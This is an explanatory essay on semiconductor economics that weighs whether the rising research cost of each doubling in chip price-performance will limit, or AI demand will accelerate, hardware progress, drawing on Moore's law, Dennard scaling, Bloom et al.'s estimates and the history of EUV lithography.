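# Whether the rising cost of chip research would stop demand for AI from speeding up hardware progress

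## What the hardware trend is and why its cost matters

The hardware trend is the long-run rise in the amount of computing that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys. It goes back to the relay and vacuum-tube machines of the 1940s, and it is one reason developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can now train models that nobody could have afforded ten years ago. But each improvement in computer chips has taken more research than the one before, and companies fund research only while they expect sales to cover its cost. Some people conclude that the trend must slow for lack of money. Others answer that advanced AI is valuable enough to fund much more research, which would speed the trend up.

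### Who makes chips and who pays to improve them

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying an electronic circuit. The basic part of the circuit is the transistor, a switch that is either on or off, and a modern processor calculates by switching billions of them. Manufacturers project light through a patterned mask onto a disc of silicon (a wafer), etch the pattern into the surface layer by layer, and cut the wafer into chips. An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. CSET's *AI Chips*, an overview from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the main differences from a general-purpose processor: an accelerator does many calculations at once instead of one after another, uses less precise numbers so that each calculation needs fewer transistors, and reaches its memory faster.

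Several kinds of companies share the cost of improving chips. Designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design the circuits. Foundries, which make chips that other companies design, develop the manufacturing process. The largest foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate memory, which had more than twenty significant producers in the 1990s. Toolmakers build the machines used in fabs, the factories where chips are made. They sold $135.1 billion of equipment in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association.

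Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI. Some of that money goes to chip designers, who pay foundries and memory makers, who buy tools. Each of these sellers can spend part of its income on research. Chip companies headquartered in the United States spent a record $76.8 billion on research and development in 2025, about 18% of their $425 billion in sales, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026).

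Research spending here means money for finding out how to make better chips. Capital spending pays for factories, machines and data centres, and much of it only produces more of what engineers already know how to make. The two overlap somewhat, because some of a foundry's capital spending goes to toolmakers, who use part of it to pay their own researchers.

### Three measures of progress

People who say chips are "getting better" may mean that clock speed, transistor density, or price-performance is improving. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs each second. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit area of chip. Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that each dollar of hardware buys.

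Moore's law, the best-known statement about chip progress, is strictly about the number of components on a chip, not any of these. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that this number would double every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. He meant the number at which each component is cheapest to make, not the largest number that engineers could manage. As The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* points out, he did not predict that computers would become exponentially faster, although people often use his name for that claim.

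More transistors on a chip do not by themselves make computing cheaper. Flamm (2004), in *Moore’s Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, set out the missing step as an identity:

cost per component = (processing cost per unit area of silicon × area of the chip) ÷ components on the chip

Moore's law concerns only the last term. To derive prices from it, Flamm used three rough regularities of the industry. A new process generation (one step in manufacturing technology, sold today under names such as "3 nm") arrived about every three years. Each generation cut the length of the smallest features by 30%, which roughly halved the area of a component (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The cost of processing a given area of good silicon stayed about constant. On those assumptions, the cost of a component halves every three years, or falls by 21% a year. Measured prices fell faster, by about 30%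 a year after adjustment for quality, for both memory chips and microprocessors from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s.

The assumption most likely to fail is that processing cost stays constant. If a new process doubles the cost of each square centimetre of silicon while halving the area of a transistor, the cost per transistor stays the same. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* reports industry estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28 nm generation, while density kept rising.

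### Why clock speed stopped

Until about 2005, few people needed to separate the three measures, because shrinking transistors improved all of them. In 1974, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues explained in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* what happens when engineers divide a transistor's voltage and all its lengths by the same factor, k. In practice, k has been about 1.4 for each process generation.

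The smaller transistor takes up 1/k² of the old area, about half, so twice as many fit on the chip. It also switches k times as fast, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each switch uses energy proportional to the transistor's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of k and the square of the voltage by k², so the energy falls by k³. The heat from a given area of chip is proportional to the number of transistors times the switching rate times the energy per switch. It therefore changes by a factor of k² × k × 1/k³ = 1, so the chip runs no hotter than its predecessor. For about the same manufacturing cost, the buyer gets twice the transistors at 1.4 times the speed, close to three times the computing.

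All of this depends on the falling voltage, which could not fall indefinitely. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current. Its threshold voltage acts as an energy barrier, but heat spreads the electrons over a range of energies, so a few always have enough to cross it. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that leakage grows about tenfold with each 100-millivolt drop in threshold voltage. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage is too small to matter. At 400 millivolts it is ten thousand times larger. By the 130 nm and 90 nm generations, in the early 2000s, leakage had become a noticeable share of a chip's total power use, and engineers could not lower the threshold much further. They also could not hold the threshold and lower only the supply voltage, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two.

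When Intel's Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 billion cycles a second, an article in ACM Queue warned that supply voltage would have to fall more slowly or stop falling. The table shows the consequences for one process generation, with k = 1.4 and the clock running as fast as the transistors allow.

| From one generation to the next | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays put |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a given area | × 2 | × 2 |
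| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy of each switch | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Heat from a given area | unchanged | × 2 |

Designers had already pushed chips to the limit of how much heat could be removed. During the 1990s they raised clock speeds faster than the transistors themselves improved, by cutting the work into shorter steps. In the late 1980s one clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic switching delays; by 2003 or 2004 it lasted 12 to 25. This raised power use more than speed. The Pentium 4 is about six times as fast as Intel's older i486 would be in the same manufacturing technology, but it uses 23 times the power. A fan and a block of metal can carry away about 130 watts from a chip, and processors reached that level in the early 2000s. Growth in single-processor performance, which had exceeded 50% a year for 16 years, slowed sharply, and clock speeds have been nearly flat ever since.

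The industry got around the problem by putting several slower processors on one chip. The extra transistors are still useful if programmers can split the task into parts that run at the same time, and AI arithmetic splits very well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that AI chips' performance on 16-bit numbers has grown by 36% a year, with further gains from shorter number formats and from circuits specialised for AI arithmetic.

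Clock speed is therefore a poor precedent for the claim that rising costs stop progress. It stalled because of how electrons behave at room temperature, which research spending can't change. Cost mattered indirectly. Chilling a chip reduces leakage, but the National Research Council judged that refrigeration usually costs far more than the gain is worth, and it expected the cost of supplying power and removing heat to increasingly affect the price of computing. Price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, reflects both physical and financial obstacles, so the dispute over research costs has to be about that measure.

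### An early statement of both sides

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) includes both sides of the dispute but doesn't weigh them against each other. In it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to estimate when computers would match the processing power of the human brain, which he put between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. His dates depended on computing power continuing to double every 12 to 18 months, and he thought it reasonable to rely on that for about fifteen years and no longer.

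In an endnote he discussed the cost of the doublings. A new chip took about 400 engineers, a modern factory could cost over $2 billion, and the world spent some $20 to $30 billion a year on chip research. These figures had grown over the years, so he warned that progress might slow if funding began to level out, "as it sooner or later will".

Much later in the paper, Bostrom predicted the reverse for the period after AI reaches human level. The value of further improvements would then "seem to skyrocket, causing funding to increase". This was one reason he expected machines far beyond human ability to follow soon after. He did not say there whether the new funding would go to software, more computers or research on better chips. The difference matters, because he had noted that buying more of the same hardware was expensive. A supercomputer with twice the power of the fastest then running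 was priced at $94 million, and he inferred that even massive extra funding would add little computing power in the short term.

The levelling-out had not happened by 2025. That year, American chip companies alone spent about three times as much on research as Bostrom's figure for the whole industry, or somewhat more than one and a half times as much after adjusting for inflation. A leading factory now costs many times his figure of $2 billion. Because the endnote gave no date for the levelling-out, this does not refute it.

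Bostrom also defined hardware progress in a way that suits this dispute. In a postscript of August 2000 he discussed Blue Gene, a supercomputer IBM was developing, which was to get its power from a very large number of processors rather than from much faster ones. He concluded that Moore's law should be read as describing how much computing power a given sum of inflation-adjusted money buys, as a note in the original paper had already proposed. Computing power per dollar had until then grown at the same pace as processor speed and chip density, but he expected that the measures might diverge, and within about five years clock speed had diverged from the others.

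### How fast price-performance is growing

The most recent measurement comes from Epoch AI, which adds up the computing performance of all the AI accelerators sold in a quarter and divides it by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates, still gave this rate in November 2026.

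Three years is a short time for such an estimate, and the growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year up to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as most spending moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A line fitted through one such jump could easily mislead, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers some 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also 49% a year. For ordinary processors, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* cites a historical doubling time of 2.3 years. The figures for AI chips show no sign so far that a lack of money is slowing the trend.

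The price-performance figures reflect pricing as well as engineering. They use the peak performance that manufacturers state, which real workloads seldom reach. Nvidia's prices include a high profit margin, whereas Epoch AI counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at roughly what the companies pay to have them made. If buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's, or if Nvidia cut its prices, measured price-performance would rise without any advance in technology. Shortages have the opposite effect because they raise prices. CNAS notes that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, so customers who rent computing may have seen little of the improvement.

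In the same data, spending on the accelerators in the sample rose sixteenfold, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while the computing power each dollar bought rose two and a half times. Bostrom's doubt about massive extra funding has not held up, since AI companies have bought most of their additional computing with larger budgets. But larger chip budgets speed up progress in chips only if the money changes what researchers find out.

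### The two arguments, premise by premise

The stopping argument has two premises:

1. Each doubling of price-performance costs more research than the one before.
2. Companies pay for that research only while they expect sales to repay it.

Supporters of this argument conclude from these points that the next doubling will eventually cost more than the market can repay, and that the trend will then slow or stop.

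The acceleration argument has three:

3. Advanced AI raises the amount that buyers will spend on computing.
4. A good part of that money reaches research on better hardware.
5. More research brings faster progress.

Its supporters conclude that demand for AI will make price-performance grow faster than it otherwise would.

There is a good deal of evidence that research costs are rising. By one count, the research effort behind each doubling of transistor density has grown about 18-fold since the early 1970s. CSET described the industry's spending on equipment and skilled staff as growing at an unsustainable rate, and held that only the continuing improvement of chips justifies it. But premises 1 and 2 don't imply that progress will stop, because costs can rise for decades without stopping it if sales rise as fast, as they have so far. The Chip Letter describes the history as a cycle in which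 better chips create a bigger market, which pays for more research, which produces better chips. The argument that progress will stop also needs the market to grow more slowly than the cost of the next step, which is a claim about buyers that neither premise includes.

Under premise 2, if research follows expected sales closely enough for weak sales to leave it short of money, then strong sales should bring it more. Anyone who uses that link to predict a slowdown has already accepted much of premise 4. The share of extra revenue that would go to research is still uncertain, since chip sellers can also use a boom to build factories for existing designs or pay their shareholders.

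A lasting acceleration in hardware progress requires sales that keep growing faster than the cost of research. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling costs 1.5 times as much research as the last, and that companies spend a fixed share of sales on it. If demand for AI makes sales grow 1.5 times over each doubling as well, the trend continues but doesn't speed up. If AI instead multiplies sales by ten once, and they then stay level, the extra money covers fewer than six further doublings before costs catch up, because six doublings would raise the cost more than elevenfold.

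Even that would not be enough without premise 5. Suppose sales triple while the cost of the next doubling rises by only 50%. The industry could then pay for that doubling twice over, and might reach it in half the time. But if the additional engineers mostly repeat one another's work or wait for the same test wafers, the doubling will arrive only a little sooner.

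## How much more research each doubling needs

The premise that each doubling needs more research than the last rests largely on figures from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which calculated the 18-fold rise in the research effort needed to double transistor density. Economists who study AI still rely on that paper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the claim that steady growth in semiconductors needs ever more research.

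The 18-fold rise in cost built up over more than twenty doublings, so each doubling cost only about 14% more than the one before. This smaller number matters more for a dispute about funding.

### Counting the researchers

Research productivity is a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort that produced it. If a thousand researchers once raised transistor density by 35% a year, and it now takes eighteen thousand to do the same, research productivity has fallen to an eighteenth of what it was. Bloom and colleagues wanted to test economic models in which this ratio stays constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate indefinitely.

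They took the growth rate from Moore's law. They assumed 35% a year for the whole period from 1971 to 2014, which is a doubling every two years if growth compounds continuously (41% if you compare each year with the last). They thought a constant rate was reasonable because the plotted line is nearly straight, and because any recent slowdown would only strengthen their result. Because the rate is constant, every change in their measure of productivity comes from the count of researchers.

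Bloom and colleagues explain in their 2017 working paper that they based this count on the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip equipment from around the world, including Intel, Fairchild, National Semiconductor, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. They divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of such people the industry could have hired with its whole research budget.

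Laboratories also buy machines and materials, but in the models being tested, equipment improves as the economy grows, so a constant number of researchers should produce constant growth. Dividing spending by wages is the right way to check that prediction. It also adjusts for talent, at least in principle, since a less able recruit earns less and adds less to the total.

By this count, research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, or 6.8% a year. Density is assumed to have grown at a constant rate, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

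### From research productivity to the cost of a doubling

The standard model of research has this form:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, S is the research effort at a given time, and c is a constant. The duplication exponent, λ, describes how much extra research at one time speeds up progress. Doubling S doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, and raises it by less if λ is below 1. The exponent β describes how quickly the work gets harder as the technology improves. If β is 0.2, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate from a given research effort by 13%. If β is zero, the work never gets harder and constant effort produces constant growth.

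Suppose that growth is steady, as Bloom and colleagues assumed. Then the right-hand side of the equation can't change over time, so the rise in S^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β) exactly. In terms of growth rates, λ times the growth of S equals β times the growth of A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of S = 35% ÷ 6.8% ≈ 5

This ratio, r, is the returns to research, meaning the number of times performance doubles when the total research done so far doubles. For example, when λ is 1, A^β rises in proportion to total research to date, so A is proportional to that total raised to the power 1/β. Doubling the total then multiplies A by 2^(1/β), so if β is 0.2, A doubles five times.

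If five doublings of density go with one doubling of research, each needs about 2^(1/5) times as much research as the last. The historical figures can be checked directly: 43 years contain 21.5 two-year doublings, and 1.144 multiplied by itself 21.5 times is 18. So each doubling costs about 14% more than its predecessor, and the cost of a doubling itself doubles in about ten years. (With λ at 1 and research effort held flat, each doubling would take about 14% longer than the one before.)

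The invented example in the previous section, in which each doubling cost 1.5 times as much as the last, therefore greatly overstated how fast costs rise for this measure. If costs rise 14% per doubling, a tenfold increase in research money covers about 17 doublings instead of fewer than six. At two years per doubling, that is more than thirty years of progress, provided r keeps its historical value.

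These figures are measured in researchers, but companies pay in money. According to the blog Nintil, which reworked the data, the graduate income used to convert spending into researchers rose from $48,450 in 1995 to $92,898 in 2015, while consumer prices rose by 55.5%. Graduates' real pay therefore grew by about 1% a year. If it kept growing at that rate, each doubling would cost about 17% more than the last in inflation-adjusted money, instead of 14%.

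The value of λ does not affect the estimate of r. When Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with λ at 0.75, research productivity fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%. But β falls in the same proportion as λ, to about 0.15, so r is still about 5. Economists disagree about λ, which affects how fast progress responds to a sudden increase in funding, but the amount of research each doubling needs in the long run depends only on r.

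Chips also look much better on r than on research productivity. For the American economy as a whole, efficiency grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5% a year. That gives a β above 3 and an r of about 0.3, so each doubling of efficiency requires around ten times as much research as the last. Of all the fields for which Bloom and colleagues found rising difficulty and could estimate β, semiconductors had the lowest value. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew quickly. They suggest that effort grew because buyers wanted better chips enough to make it worth paying for research that yielded less and less per person. Much of the 6.8% annual fall reflects this willingness to pay, so it is weak evidence that the field is running out of ideas.

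### The same sum with other measures

The previous section showed that density can improve at a different rate from speed and price, so the table repeats the calculation for several other measures of progress. It uses the growth rates from that section, converted to continuous compounding. For research effort, every row uses the growth rate of 6.8% a year that Bloom and colleagues found for 1971 to 2014.

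| Measure | Period | Growth a year | r | Extra cost of each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1971–2014 | 35% | 5.1 | 14% |
| Speed of a single processor | 16 years to the early 2000s | 41% | 6.0 | 12% |
| Clock speed | since about 2005 | near 0 | near 0 | no useful figure |
| Price of chips, adjusted for quality | mid-1970s to mid-1990s | 36% | 5.2 | 14% |
| Price-performance, ordinary processors | historical | 30% | 4.4 | 17% |
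| Price-performance, AI accelerators | 2023–2025 | 40% | 5.9 | 13% |

The calculation doesn't work for clock speed. If clock speed had risen by 1% a year after 2005, r would be 0.15 and each doubling would need over a hundred times as much research as the last. That isn't a reliable estimate, because once heat stopped clocks from getting faster, designers used their extra transistors for more processors, so the industry's whole research budget is the wrong thing to divide by. More fundamentally, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, explains that the model suits a technology only if exponentially growing research should eventually make it improve exponentially too. Clock speed has not met that condition since 2005.

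The row above it, for the speed of a single processor, shows how r can mislead forecasters. An economist who calculated r in the early 2000s would have found a value of about 6, better than for density, just as the growth in speed was ending. The model assumes that difficulty rises smoothly with each doubling, so a physical barrier does not affect r until progress has already reached it.

For price-performance, the measure that matters here, r is between 4.4 and 5.9, close to the figure for density. The last row is the least reliable because it covers only three years, and the research series it depends on ended nine years before that period began. If research effort has since grown by 10% a year, r for AI accelerators is 4 and each doubling needs 19% more research than the last.

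### Whose research to include

A company's research budget covers more than fitting more transistors on a chip. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductor devices; by 2010 only 8% were. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried several other counts. The "narrow" counts included each company's research only in proportion to the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. The "broad" count included all the research of specialist chip companies and used patents only to estimate the chip research of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Some versions also halved the weight of conglomerates and of newer companies that make memory or other chips. The last two columns below are derived from their figures.

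| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | r | Extra cost of each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 7.3 | 10% |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 6.3 | 12% |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.1 | 14% |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 4.6 | 16% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 2.6 | 31% |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 2.6 | 31% |

The last two rows mostly reflect Intel's growth. In 1971 Intel was a small company with 0.4% of the industry's research, so its budget was bound to grow much faster than the total. Leaving out the companies that did most of the early work understates how much research the early doublings needed, which exaggerates the increase since then. Bloom and colleagues recognised this problem and deliberately included companies that are no longer household names.

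Nintil raised a different possibility, that research got harder at Intel rather than across the industry. Intel's research budget is by far the largest in the data, and it rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its smaller rival AMD rose only 2.4-fold. AMD nevertheless improved its processors about sixfold on one speed test between 2016 and 2020, while Intel improved its own 1.5-fold. This comparison makes AMD look better than it should, because AMD started from a much weaker product and has TSMC make its chips. TSMC and its suppliers therefore paid for much of the research behind AMD's gains.

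So Nintil repeated the calculation for only TSMC and the toolmakers, which manufacture chips or equip the factories but do not design processors. Their spending rose about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015. The rise is 8.1-fold when divided by graduate wages and close to tenfold when divided by consumer prices. (Nintil gives 8.3 for consumer prices, but that figure is based on an 80% rise in prices, when the actual rise was 55.5%.) Bloom and colleagues also tried dividing by national income per person and got similar results. American wages are an odd measure to use for engineers in Taiwan and the Netherlands, but the finding evidently doesn't depend on the choice of divisor.

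The eightfold rise is much steeper than the narrow estimate in the table because it took 20 years instead of 43, although Nintil took the two to agree. The rise equals 10.5% a year, which puts r at 3.3 and the extra cost of each doubling at 23%. TSMC was a young company in 1995, so this figure has some of the same bias as the one for Intel. Still, it suggests that the cost of manufacturing research, as distinct from design research, has risen faster than the industry average.

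### Whether a percentage is the right unit

Some critics object that Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a steady flow of them produces steady percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why that should be the benchmark, and Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, showed how much the result depends on it. The same data show a large fall in research productivity if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors to a chip, but a 64,000-fold rise if each idea adds a fixed number. The 64,000 figure is the growth in the yearly transistor gain, about 1.16 million-fold from 1971 to 2014, divided by the 18-fold rise in researchers.

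A growth rate can fall even when new ideas are no harder to find. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives the example of a cook who invents one new recipe a year, with the same effort each time. The new recipe adds 10% to a collection of ten but only 1% to a collection of a hundred.

Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They write that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", and in a reply to Guzey and colleagues they defended only that claim. The criticism is a good point about creativity, but it has little force in a dispute about money, where the premise concerns the cost of a doubling and does not mention ideas. The cook's collection needs ten new recipes to double the first time and a hundred later on, so the later doubling costs more.

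Guzey and colleagues had a second line of attack, aimed at the 18 itself. They tried to show that four adjustments could wipe it out:

1. Leave out research unrelated to semiconductors, as in the narrow count. The rise in effort shrinks from 18-fold to 8-fold.
2. Assume that half of the remaining research now goes to other semiconductor products, such as solar cells and sensors. That leaves 4-fold.
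3. Assume that software companies have drawn away the best people, so that a typical chip researcher has slipped from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th and has a quarter as many ideas. Now there is no rise at all.
4. Assume that the companies have become old and bureaucratic, which doubles the number of researchers needed for the same result. Ideas have then become twice as easy to find.

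Only the first of these comes from data on the chip industry. The third extrapolates from studies of mathematically gifted young people, which found that those at the very top were about six times as likely to obtain a patent as those just inside the top 1%. Guzey and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and think it implausible that the number of researchers per doubling really stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues replied by asking whether anyone believes that no more people of equal ability were working on Moore's law in 2005 than in 1975. They had argued earlier that dividing spending by wages already corrects for talent. Guzey and colleagues answered that this works only if pay tracks ability closely, for which Bloom and colleagues gave no evidence.

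Only the first two of the four steps should change the estimate of what a doubling costs. They leave out research that was never meant to raise density, and accepting both in full puts r at about 11, with each doubling costing about 7% more than the last. The other two steps explain why doublings have become more expensive. If talented people have left for software, or managers have slowed everyone down, chip companies still have to pay for the extra staff. Whether the expense comes from these causes or from harder research problems would matter only to someone who hoped to reverse the trend, since a company can change how it is organised but not how hard the problems are.

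What's New Under the Sun notes that for research on density to have stayed as productive as ever, its share of all semiconductor research would have had to fall from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. Intel's patents show that roughly this kind of fall can happen at one company. The narrow count already adjusts for such shifts at each company and still shows an eightfold rise.

### Other estimates of r

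The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) models how quickly AI might go from useful to better than people at nearly all mental work. Davidson measured hardware progress by computing per dollar, which he estimated had recently grown by about 25% a year while inflation-adjusted investment in hardware research grew by about 5%, a ratio of 5. His fuller estimate, based on graphics processors (the family that includes Nvidia's AI accelerators) from 2006 to 2022, is 5.2, with a range from 4.3 to 7.1. Across that range, each doubling needs between 10% and 17% more research than the last. Bloom and colleagues used a different period, measure of progress and inflation adjustment, so the agreement between the two results makes them somewhat more credible.

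Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, starts from Davidson's figure but arrives at a much less favourable one. Its default settings for hardware are a λ of 0.14 and a β of 0.0769. Dividing λ by β gives an r of 1.8, which means each doubling would need 46% more research than the last.

The difference comes from a discount that Epoch AI applied to λ. It first took a λ of 0.4 for human research effort from work on a chess program, and set β to 0.0769 so that λ ÷ β matched Davidson's 5.2. It then multiplied λ by 0.35 without changing β, on the view that extra money does not turn fully into extra research labour. This discount would make sense if the 5.2 described returns to researchers, but it seems to describe returns to money already. Davidson forecasts that real investment growing at 17% a year would eventually raise computing per dollar by 88% a year, and 88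 ÷ 17 is about 5.2. If he did measure returns to money, the discount does not belong there.

The historical record also fits an r of 1.8 poorly. With research effort growing at 6.8% a year, that r can sustain density growth of only about 12% a year, so growth would have fallen gradually towards that rate. Bloom and colleagues treated growth as near 35% throughout. The test is not decisive, because with a β as small as 0.0769 the decline would be slow. After 43 years, density would still be growing at about 22% a year, a little over 60% of the original rate. A fall that large should be visible in four decades of data, but the much smaller fall over ten or fifteen years would be easy to miss.

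None of these estimates requires knowing how much the world spends on chip research, because r depends only on growth rates. *GATE* puts the total at $100 billion a year by scaling up Intel's budget using an assumed pattern of company sizes, and allows for a tenfold error in either direction. A count that always misses half of the research still gives the right r. But r can be wrong if the missing share changes, as it did when chip designers handed manufacturing over to foundries, and when companies like Google began to design chips within much larger research budgets.

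The spread in r matters because a tenfold increase in research spending covers about 3.3 × r doublings before costs have also risen tenfold. That is 24 doublings with the narrow count, 17 with the main estimate, 11 with the figures for TSMC and the toolmakers, and only 6 with *GATE*'s default settings.

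## What factories, tools and chip designs cost

The estimates of r count only research, but bringing a better chip to market takes more than research. Engineers have to develop a new manufacturing process, a chipmaker has to build and equip a factory to run it, and a design team has to produce a chip for it. Published figures often combine these costs. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors*, for example, gives a single figure of up to $20 billion for a leading factory and the process research behind it.

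Research, design and factory costs respond differently to demand. Process research and chip design are fixed costs, the same whether a company sells a thousand chips or ten million, so a bigger market lowers their cost per chip. A factory is a fixed cost only until it is full. After that, making twice as many chips takes twice as many factories, so strong demand from AI doesn't lower the factory cost per chip.

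### Developing a process

Process research pays for engineers, test wafers and experimental machines. A new generation usually needs new transistor shapes, new materials and more accurate ways of printing and measuring patterns, all ready at the same time. Chipmakers seldom publish what one generation cost to develop, because their accounts give a single research total for each year. According to Conversable Economist, a blog on economic research, TSMC typically spends 30% to 50% of its revenue on capital, and with research included the total is often more than 40% to 60%. Research therefore takes roughly a tenth of revenue, and factories and machines take several times as much. Research spending has still grown quickly, as in the eightfold rise Nintil reported for TSMC and the toolmakers.

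The best-documented example is extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints the finest patterns on today's advanced chips. Shorter wavelengths of light can print smaller features. When the Dutch company ASML started making lithography machines in 1984, the industry used light with a wavelength of 436 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin per second, striking each one twice, and turns them into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun.

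*Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, dates the first EUV images to the mid-1980s, when Hiroo Kinoshita projected them in Japan. The first product with a chip made with EUV, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme in 1997, had predicted volume production in 2006. Much of the later delay came from the light source. A machine needed 250 watts of EUV light to process 125 wafers an hour, and chipmakers could not afford to use it at lower output.

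American national laboratories did much of the early work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography with public money, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent an estimated $1 billion from 1991 to 2005 on advanced lithography, a wider field than EUV. Intel approved $200 million for its own EUV research in 1992. When the Department of Energy stopped funding the laboratories' programme a few years later, Intel paid to keep the researchers together, then led a group of companies that paid the laboratories $250 million. Intel announced in 1997 that the group hoped to have EUV in factories early in the next decade.

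Chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001, and research budgets suffered across the industry. Intel, whose sales of PC processors held up, kept investing. It put $20 million into Cymer, which was developing EUV light sources, and bought $90 million of bonds from Nikon, then ASML's rival, partly to keep Nikon working on EUV.

The largest sum came from ASML, which spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to its *EUV lithography systems*. It also bought Cymer for about $2.5 billion. ASML's customers contributed in 2012, but less than is usually reported. VerWey writes that Intel committed $4 billion and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, but most of that money bought ASML shares, and ASML passed the proceeds to its existing shareholders. The three companies promised €1.38 billion for research. Intel promised €829 million of this, and bit-tech's *Intel invests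 in ASML for EUV, 450mm wafers* (2012) reported that €553 million of Intel's share was for machines to handle larger wafers, a project the industry later dropped. That left €276 million from Intel for EUV.

DARPA, Intel and its partners, and ASML contributed a little over $8 billion in total to EUV development, not counting the purchase of Cymer. The true total is higher because this figure excludes the Japanese programmes, the work of suppliers such as the optics maker Zeiss, and chipmakers' spending on learning to use the machines. It also excludes spending on methods that failed. In 1997 an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace existing lithography. Canon had invested heavily in X-rays and Nikon in electron beams, and both gave up.

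Even so, $8 billion is less than a third of the estimated price of one 2 nm factory. The research was hard to fund because the earliest sponsors paid some thirty years before the first sale. Companies behaved roughly in line with premise 2, paying for research only while they expected sales to repay it, but governments paid for the years when no company could count on a return.

### Factories and Rock's law

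According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab costs about $10 billion and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years to build. It contains 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. Machines account for 70% to 80% of the cost of a modern fab, according to Quartz (2026). Semiconductor Digest reports that machines cost about the same in the United States as in Taiwan but construction costs about twice as much, so building a fab in the United States instead of Taiwan would add roughly a quarter to the total cost.

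Chipmaking machines have become much more expensive, though their prices have risen more slowly since the late 1990s. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalled that a piece of equipment cost about $12,000 when he co-founded Intel in 1968, and expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years, which would be a doubling about every three years. ASML and Nikon quoted $15 million to $20 million for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in 2001, but ASML's first pre-production model cost $120 million in 2010. The newest type costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). The price of the most expensive tool has therefore doubled about every six years since the late 1990s.

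An expensive lithography machine can still save money if it reduces the number of steps needed to make a chip. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs nine lithography steps with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and 34 with older ones. Each extra step takes time and materials and can introduce defects.

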